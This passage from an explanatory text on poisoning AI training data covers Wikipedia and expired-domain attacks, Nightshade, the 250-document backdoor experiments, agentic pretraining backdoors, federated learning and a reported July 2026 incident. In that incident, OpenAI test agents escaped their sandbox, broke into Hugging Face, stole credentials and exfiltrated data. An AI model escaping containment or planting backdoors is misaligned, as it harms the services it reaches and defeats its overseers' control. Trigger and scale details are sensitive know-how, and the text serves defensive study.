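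With the best value of $a$, the result was 6.5 percent. An attacker who edited 100 articles once each could expect six or seven of the changes to survive in the snapshot. The researchers estimated how long false statements last from the comments that editors left when reverting changes between January 2021 and June 2022, and made no edits themselves.

Nobody could realistically poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, because the site would block an account that edited so many articles. But an attacker interested in a few topics could avoid a block by editing fewer articles, and could try the same article again after each reversion. Smaller editions were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 had a higher estimated rate than English, and the highest was 25.3 percent. Snapshots of small editions finish sooner, so their timing is easier to predict. Models for those languages also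 often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

### Hashes and changes to the timing

To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash $H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$ along with its link. The user's software computes $H(x_i')$ for the downloaded image $x_i'$ and discards the image unless the two hashes match. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

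Harmless changes to an image also alter its hash, and websites often compress, crop or resize their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC-3M with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost two-thirds of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes by comparing how images look, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that produces the same perceptual hash as the original.

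Hashes also help only if the download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets in the table published SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The later datasets OBELISC, Falcon RefinedWeb and MMC4-FF had no such hashes.

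A matching hash, like a valid signature on a model file, does not show that the content is harmless. A poisoned image would pass the check if an attacker already controlled the website when the maintainers first visited it, or if the maintainers computed the hashes only after the domain had changed owners.

Hashes cannot prevent frontrunning either, because the false sentence is part of the official snapshot and every user receives the same copy. Wikipedia could instead copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. The researchers calculate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of articles, given an average of 2.5 hours before editors revert a malicious change. That leaves 10.5 percent exposed, which is more than the 6.5 percent they estimate for the attack without this defense. The two figures are hard to compare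 because the 6.5 percent is a deliberate underestimate, while a minority of edits that survive for a very long time raises the 2.5-hour average.

Delaying publication looks more promising. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. According to the paper, a five-minute wait would catch 50 percent of malicious edits and a day's wait would catch 90 percent. Some false statements would still get through, particularly in articles few people read, and so would text that looks correct to human editors but is designed to affect a model. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper's summary of its disclosures mentions no change to the snapshots.

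The paper offers no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages used to train many language models. The archived pages have no trusted originals to be compared with, and no community of editors checks them for vandalism. A developer could accept a caption only if many websites give the same one for an image, but an attacker could respond by setting up many websites. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully. Developers must therefore rely on automatic filters, which can remove obvious junk but may miss text that an attacker has written to look ordinary.

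### Storage that outsiders can write to

An attacker who can write to the storage that holds a dataset or model can alter it without waiting for a domain to expire. In September 2023, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed that Microsoft researchers had accidentally given outsiders this access. The researchers had posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a token, a string of characters that grants access to anyone who has it.

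This token gave access to the entire storage account rather than only the models, and it let people overwrite and delete files as well as read them. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. The link had been public since 2020. Microsoft cancelled the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have replaced the published models, and that the file format allowed a model to run hidden commands when somebody loaded it. Neither company reported that anyone had done this. Microsoft's researchers had trained the published models to resist input attacks, but that training would not have stopped someone from replacing the files. Tokens of this kind are also hard to monitor, because Microsoft's storage service keeps no central list of the ones customers create.

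In December 2023, the security company Lasso reported more than 1,600 working Hugging Face access tokens exposed in public code, 655 of which had write access. Some gave control of the download pages for well-known language models, including Meta's Llama 2.

A hosting service can also fail to isolate its customers from one another. In April 2024, Wiz reported that it had uploaded a model to Hugging Face that ran commands when the service loaded it. Its researchers used this access to obtain credentials that could have let them reach other customers' private models. They also found that they could overwrite files in the shared store of software images from which the site ran customers' applications. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix both problems.

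The following month, Wiz reported a similar flaw at Replicate, another service that runs customers' models, which Replicate had already fixed. An attacker could use a malicious model to read or change requests in a queue shared by many customers. Changing a request in this way would be an input attack. Both findings come from tests by Wiz's own researchers and don't show that a criminal had exploited either flaw.

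Hugging Face keeps the history of each dataset and model, so besides checking hashes, users can guard against replaced files by requesting a specific version instead of the latest. This protects someone who chose a version before the attacker changed the dataset, but not someone who first downloads it afterwards.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reported in August that it had been testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, which ran as agents with access to software tools. The agents escaped from the isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test problems.

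Hugging Face automatically opens uploaded datasets to show visitors the first few rows. The agents gained access by uploading a dataset whose files pointed to locations on Hugging Face's own server, so the preview displayed confidential information, including passwords for other systems. They later used a different flaw in the same service to run commands. The agents used the dataset to attack the host rather than to poison a model, but they could have used the resulting access for poisoning.

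Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It released a longer account on 27 July. According to a summary of that account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company found that the intruders had read an internal database but had not written to it, and that the intrusion had not affected customer-facing models and datasets.

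The agents did, however, add files to public dataset pages. According to OpenAI, they used one public dataset to send commands to the servers they had taken over and to collect the results. They also copied private data into public datasets. In one case, they split an encrypted 16-megabyte archive into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset they had "repurposed". In its chapter on the intrusion, OpenAI does not say who owned that dataset or whether the agents changed any examples already in it.

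Agents uploaded new material to public dataset repositories, but neither company reports that they altered existing training examples or the parameters of a public model. Hugging Face found no evidence of such changes, which is reassuring because the site records each change to a dataset, but it is not proof. The agents had found 14 users' credentials with write access to the platform. A change made with stolen credentials can look like one made by the account's owner, so the record may not show who made it.

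The two companies' accounts also differ slightly on Hugging Face's own code. According to noze, Hugging Face's July review found no unauthorised changes to it. OpenAI later reported that the agents had modified one private code repository and proposed a change that never became part of the released software.

A problem in OpenAI's systems closely resembled split-view poisoning. On 9 July, agents tricked an internal storage service into storing their own software image under the name of a trusted one. Any program that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A program that checked the image's hash would have detected the difference.

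### Propaganda and a hot-dog contest

False material on the web can affect a chatbot's answer without poisoning the model, as in the earlier example of the headphone review site. It becomes poison only if a developer trains the model on it and the model changes as a result.

Poisoned training data is easily confused with false content that a chatbot finds through a web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web article about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. He made up a contest and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the story. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through a web search, because developers do not collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day.

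The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was producing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, the group suggested that they might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". This motive is an inference, though the volume of articles is well documented.

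In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to articles from the network. Those links are good evidence that chatbots were retrieving the network's articles. The 33 percent figure depends heavily on the questions, some of which assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

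Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5 percent of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 percent. Most of the references came in answers to narrow questions with few reliable sources. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in available information and found little evidence of successful grooming.

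Neither study shows that the network changed a trained model. To test that, researchers would need to switch off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles, or at least models whose training data ended before and after the articles appeared. The second comparison would be imperfect because successive models differ in many other ways and the same claims appear on other websites.

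### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Some people try to poison training data in protest against AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports on Poison Fountain, a project that people working in the AI industry started in January. They ask website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect information, hoping that crawlers will collect the pages and developers will train on them.

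Red Hot Cyber presents the resulting damage to models as established but gives no measurements. Server records can show a website owner that a crawler downloaded a page, but not whether the page affected a model. The developer may discard the page before training, or the model may learn from so many correct pages on the same subject that the errors have no noticeable effect. To test how many poisoned pages an attacker would need, researchers have trained models on data they poisoned themselves.

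Nightshade, a program that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online, has better experimental evidence behind it. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described the method in 2023 and released the program in January 2024. They hoped to make training on artists' work without permission so costly that companies would pay for licences instead.

Suppose an artist posts a picture of a dog, $x$. Nightshade takes a picture of something else, such as a cat $x^a$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the two pictures similar to an image model:

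$$\min_\delta \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert \quad\text{subject to a limit on the visible change.}$$

$F$ is the part of an image model that converts a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption still mentions a dog. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat, and starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. The mathematics resembles that of an input attack, but the altered picture does its damage by changing the model during training.

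Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 images altered with their tool, Nightshade, could corrupt the pictures of a given subject produced by Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few were enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. Poisoning "dog" also damaged results for related words, such as "puppy". The researchers added the poisoned images to the training data themselves, so their tests show that Nightshade can change a model but not that it has changed a commercial one.

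People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in the first five days, according to its developers, but that figure does not show how many altered pictures they posted or how many entered a training set. Developers of image models can also look for such pictures. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that recognised images altered by Nightshade with more than 99 percent accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. They trained it on examples made with Nightshade, which anyone can download.

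## More training data: better accuracy and more openings

Language models make fewer errors when they train on more text, so developers gather it from millions of websites. Each extra site also gives an outsider another place to plant poison. Adding clean text weakens some kinds of poisoning, but not all. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the same 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

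### How much more data helps

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a formula for the model's average loss per token after training:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The last term is the part of the loss that more data can remove.

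Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula using data recovered from a chart in the original paper and got 0.37, with $B$ at about 2,085. With their values, the data term is about 0.43 for a model trained on 12 billion tokens and about 0.14 for one trained on 260 billion. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this increase in data would lower the total loss from about 2.39 to 2.10. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would fall from about 11 to 8, so the model would be about as uncertain as someone choosing between 8 equally likely tokens instead of 11.

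Each tenfold increase in data removes about 57 percent of the remaining data term. The first increase, from 12 to 120 billion tokens, would lower the loss by 0.24, and the next by only 0.11. The formula assumes that the new text is as useful as the old.

### More sources and more attackers

Suppose a dataset comes from $k$ independent sources and an attacker has compromised each with probability $p$. The chance that at least one is compromised is

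$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 percent and there are 1,000 sources, the chance is about 63 percent. The table combines this with the data term, assuming each source supplies the same amount of text. The value of $p$ is illustrative.

| Sources | Data term, relative to 10 sources | Chance of at least one compromised source | Expected number of compromised sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
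| 100 | 43% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 99.995% | 10 |

Real sources are neither independent nor equally secure. One person can buy hundreds of expired domains, and a hospital's records are harder to alter than a comment page. The table also equates more data with more sources. A developer can lower the loss by training on more text from the same few publishers, which adds no new publishers who could be compromised. But web datasets have grown mainly by including more sites, and a wide range of sites also gives a model training data on more subjects.

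Adding data sources helps an attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the dataset, each new source would make the others less dangerous. One of 10,000 equal sources, for example, supplies only 0.01 percent of the data, so compromising it might not do much harm.

For example, suppose an attacker has put 1,000 poisoned pages on the web and needs 250 of them in a dataset for the attack to succeed. A developer who collects a random 5 percent of the web would pick up about 50, which is too few. A developer who collects 50 percent would pick up about 500, which is enough, even though the poisoning rate is the same in both datasets.

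Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1 percent in a 2024 study. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that work by Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each version with three random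 seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. An attacker might use this behaviour to make a model useless on certain web pages. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

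To test a model, they gave it 300 passages it had not seen, with and without the trigger at the end, and let it continue each one. They then calculated the perplexity of the continuations. For a continuation with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid \text{everything before } x_i)\Big).$$

Perplexity is low for fluent text, where each token is fairly likely given the ones before it, and very high for random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if average perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

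The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the largest model's data would have required more than 600 times as many poisoned tokens.

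The effect differed across model sizes. Charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, while the larger models ended with increases of roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four models ended with increases of about 355 to 460.

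The same charts show when the backdoor appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger after about 45 percent of its training. The two largest models began after 55 to 60 percent, and the smallest after about 75 percent. With 500 documents, all four models began to respond after about 20 to 25 percent, and the response then grew quickly. In both cases, the two largest models had been trained on between 100 and 150 poisoned documents by the time they began to respond. This fits the attack's failure with 100 documents and suggests that fewer than 250 might be enough for large models, although nobody tested a number between 100 and 250.

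A developer who tested an early checkpoint could therefore have found no sign of the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger. The poisoned examples would already have been in the training data, and some would have changed the model's parameters.

### Tests with other models and behaviours

Making a model produce gibberish is an unusually crude goal, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make models switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Because training many more models from scratch would have been too expensive, they resumed training Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter language model whose developers had released its checkpoints and training settings.

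The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent by changing how many batches contained poison and how much poison each contained. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The examples were less effective when a large part of each batch was poisoned. A model adjusts its parameters only once per batch, so the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data to learn the attack. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would rarely face this problem, because few of the documents would end up in the same batch.

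In another test, they trained three Pythia checkpoints only on poisoned batches. The checkpoints came from about a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through, and near the end. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though they had been trained on very different amounts of clean text. Four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

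The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

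| Training | Behaviour after the trigger | What the researchers varied | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from scratch | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion training tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Pythia, from three checkpoints | Switches to German | Amount of clean text already read | About 4,100, in four batches |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples | Similar for all sizes |
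| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | 50 to 90 |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers fitted a formula for the attack success rate with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\text{success}\approx\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{m}}.$$

To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows, the number of poisoned examples $m$ has to increase extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size $n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require only about five more poisoned ones. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

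*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports similar results from smaller fine-tuning experiments, with a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the trigger made the model reply only "Sure" to harmful requests. A poisoned model can therefore learn the response in its training examples without learning the more dangerous behaviour the attacker wants.

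### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

Suppose 250 web pages claim that a drug is safe during pregnancy and 750 correctly state that it is not. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the false answer 25 percent of the time. If the developer collected more pages and ended up with 75,000 correct ones and the same 250 false ones, that rate would drop to about 0.3 percent. The correct pages dilute the false ones because they answer the same question.

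Suppose 250 poisoned pages contain an invented word followed by gibberish, and no clean page contains the word. Gibberish then follows the word every time it appears, and the clean pages provide no counterexamples, whether there are 1,000 of them or a billion.

The simplified classifier used earlier to explain BadNets, with the score $s=w\cdot x+v\,t$, makes this argument more precise. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is $t\,\partial L/\partial s$, which is zero for every clean example because $t=0$.

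Suppose the dataset has $n$ examples, of which $m$ are poisoned, and the training program goes through it once in batches of $b$. There are $n/b$ batches, and on average a share $m/n$ of each is poisoned. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar g$ is the average gradient on a poisoned example, the total change in $v$ is about

$$-\eta\,\bar g\cdot\frac nb\cdot\frac mn=-\frac{\eta\,m\,\bar g}{b}.$$

The size of the dataset, $n$, cancels out. A larger dataset makes the poison rarer in each batch, but it also means more batches.

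This is only an intuition. In a real network, no parameter is reserved for the trigger, so training on clean text can partly overwrite what the model has learned about it. Developers also change the step size and batch size for larger models. The formula suggests an attacker would need 16 times as many poisoned examples if the step size were 16 times smaller. When Souly and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo, the number rose less than fivefold, from 20 to 90.

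Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments described earlier. In one experiment, a language model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German for 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

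Neither the count nor the rate of poisoned examples is enough to predict this result. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all were. The clean lists, like the unmarked stop signs in the BadNets experiment, may have left the trigger as the only feature that predicted the hidden behaviour. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect, so their results are not a reason to expect ordinary web text to strengthen every backdoor.

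### When the poisoning rate matters

A poisoner may want to make the whole model worse instead of adding a hidden behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that this damage depends on the poisoning rate. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with different amounts of poison. The poisoned examples contained a trigger, which was a rare repeated character, followed by either random text or a French translation. They then compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text without the trigger to that of a clean model of the same design.

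If $\epsilon$ is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\approx C\,\epsilon^{a}.$$

The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and during training, but $a$ was generally not a whole number. This surprised the researchers because simple theories predict that $a$ should be 2.

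A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows why. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on clean data and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on poisoned data. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=\epsilon$, where the clean loss is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$. Doubling the poisoning rate therefore doubles the error in the parameter and quadruples the clean loss. Halder and colleagues prove that a similar result holds whenever the loss varies smoothly and clean training has reached its optimum.

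To explain the other values, they studied a form of regression in which rare examples have very large values. These examples carry useful information, but giving them full weight also gives poison more influence. If the learner limits extreme values as well as possible, the damage scales as the poisoning rate raised to the power $q/(q+2)$ when there are only a few clean examples per feature, and $2-2/q$ when there are many. The parameter $q$ describes how quickly large values become rare. For $q=2$, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poisoning rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold when clean data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is plentiful.

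A single poisoned example can have a large effect on a feature with few clean examples, but many clean examples outweigh the poison. A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme case of a feature with few clean examples, because it has none. But Halder and colleagues proved their results for a highly simplified regression, and applying them to language models requires assumptions they have not established.

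Their measurements do not conflict with Souly and colleagues' result, because the two groups measured different kinds of damage. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. With illustrative values of 1 for $C$ and 0.5 for $a$, that share would raise perplexity on clean text by only about 0.13 percent, so a model could learn a backdoor without getting noticeably worse in general. Pythia's scores on seven standard tests changed by at most one percentage point after Souly and colleagues poisoned it.

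### Medical misinformation

False medical claims fall between these two cases. They need no trigger, and correct text on the same subject can contradict them, but there may be little such text. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile text collection with medical misinformation written by a language model, then trained models on the result.

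In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with false statements about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned model produced 4.8 percent more harmful content than a clean one. The increase is modest, but anyone who asked about vaccines could encounter the harmful content, whereas a backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger.

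The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public tests that developers commonly use to evaluate medical language models. These tests contain mostly multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can answer those correctly but still repeat a false claim when it writes freely about the same subject.

The false articles' share of the whole dataset understates the extent of the poisoning, as it did with the glasses in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack. If text about vaccines made up 0.01 percent of a dataset, for example, the false articles would be about a tenth of the training text on vaccines. That share matters more to a poisoner who wants to change what a model learns about one topic.

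Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total. This estimate assumes that the number of articles must grow in proportion to the dataset. That may be reasonable for false claims, because a larger dataset is likely to include more correct text about vaccines, but Alber and colleagues did not test it at that scale.

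They also proposed a way to check a model's answers after training. Their program picks out medical claims, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks for them in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. It flagged 91.9 percent of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7 percent, which implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm. The check doesn't need access to the training data, but it could reject a correct claim that is too recent to appear in the graph.

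### Larger models and more dangerous behaviour

A larger model may learn from fewer examples, including poisoned ones. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster. Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of clean data together, so their main experiment cannot separate the two effects. Larger models might have been easier to poison, and the extra clean data might have offset this.

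In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of data, 100 billion tokens each, with a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. This is much more dangerous than producing gibberish, because the attacker can change the program at any time without altering the model.

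The researchers tried two triggers. One was a sequence of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on some of the company's computers. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Success with a natural file path | Success with unusual characters |
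|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the documents. The results in the table come from ordinary-looking texts, such as technical notes, which stated that the trigger should lead to the command. When the researchers instead used sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the success rates for the largest model were only 3.2 and 0.0 percent. The more effective documents were also harder to recognise because they did not look like chatbot conversations.

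The backdoor survived further training on clean examples, on people's preferences between answers and on command-line tasks. In the largest model, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0 percent after the training on clean examples and 92.7 percent after the training on command-line tasks. On standard tests taken after pretraining, poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5 percent and clean ones 58.3 percent.

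This attack needed far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the unusual characters triggered the command in 1.4 percent of tasks. They ran that experiment only once, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8 percent, so the exact figures are unreliable. Every dataset was the same size, so lowering the poisoning rate also lowered the number of poisoned documents. The experiment therefore shows that a harder goal needs more poisoned documents, but not whether that number must grow with the dataset.

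Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30 percent.

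That test favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose examples this way. Hu and colleagues' clean training did not target the backdoor, which may partly explain why it survived.

Davies and Gal (2025), two of Souly's co-authors, wrote in an announcement that 250 documents could create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this only for the one simple behaviour tested and for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models are far bigger, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account that the pattern may not hold for them or for more complex behaviour.

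### Getting 250 documents into a dataset

Writing 250 documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into a dataset. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and argues that the lower number does not help attackers much, because an attacker who was sure of getting one poisoned page into a dataset could simply make that page longer. The expired domains and Wikipedia edits described earlier give attackers access, but a developer may still discard a page as a duplicate or low-quality text before training.

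*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text posted in the comment section of a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching a training dataset. The comment has to appear on the page, a crawler has to copy it, and it has to pass the developer's filters. The results suggest that adding poison to a page does not make the filters more likely to reject it as low-quality.

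If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, an attacker who wants $m$ documents in the dataset needs about $m/r$ attempts. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, inserting 250 documents requires comments on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages and consider it achievable with software that posts comments automatically. At the same rate, the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack would require comments on nearly 400 million pages.

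## Federated learning: pooling updates instead of data

In federated learning, participants such as phones, banks or hospitals keep their data and send only changes to a shared model, so nobody else can check the data for poison. An attacker can take part in the training, whereas one who posts poisoned text on the web has to hope that a crawler copies it and the developer's filters keep it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in the shared model in one round of training. The encryption that protects participants' privacy also makes such an attack harder to detect. Later researchers disagree about how serious the threat is in systems with millions of users.

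### One round of federated averaging

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for data stored on phones. The text people type is ideal for training a keyboard to suggest the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages.

At the start of a round, the server picks a random group of participants and sends them the current parameters, $\theta_t$. Participant $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples and returns the new parameters, $\theta_{t+1}^k$. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more examples:

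$$\theta_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the group's total number of examples. If two phones with 100 and 300 examples return the values 2 and 4 for some parameter, its new value is $0.25\cdot 2+0.75\cdot 4=3.5$. The server then starts another round with a new group.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that use federated learning. Banks may not want competitors to see their customers' records, and privacy laws often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues reported that 20 hospitals and other institutes had used federated learning to train a shared model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need.

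McMahan and colleagues argued that federated learning reduces the attack surface, because an attacker can no longer steal the data from a central store. But it may increase the attack surface for poisoning, because an attacker could influence training through any participating device, and the server cannot check how many examples a participant really has.

### Replacing the shared model

Suppose ten participants with equal amounts of data are training a model with one parameter, currently 5. Nine are honest, and their training would change the parameter by −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These changes add up to zero, as honest changes roughly do when a model has almost finished learning.

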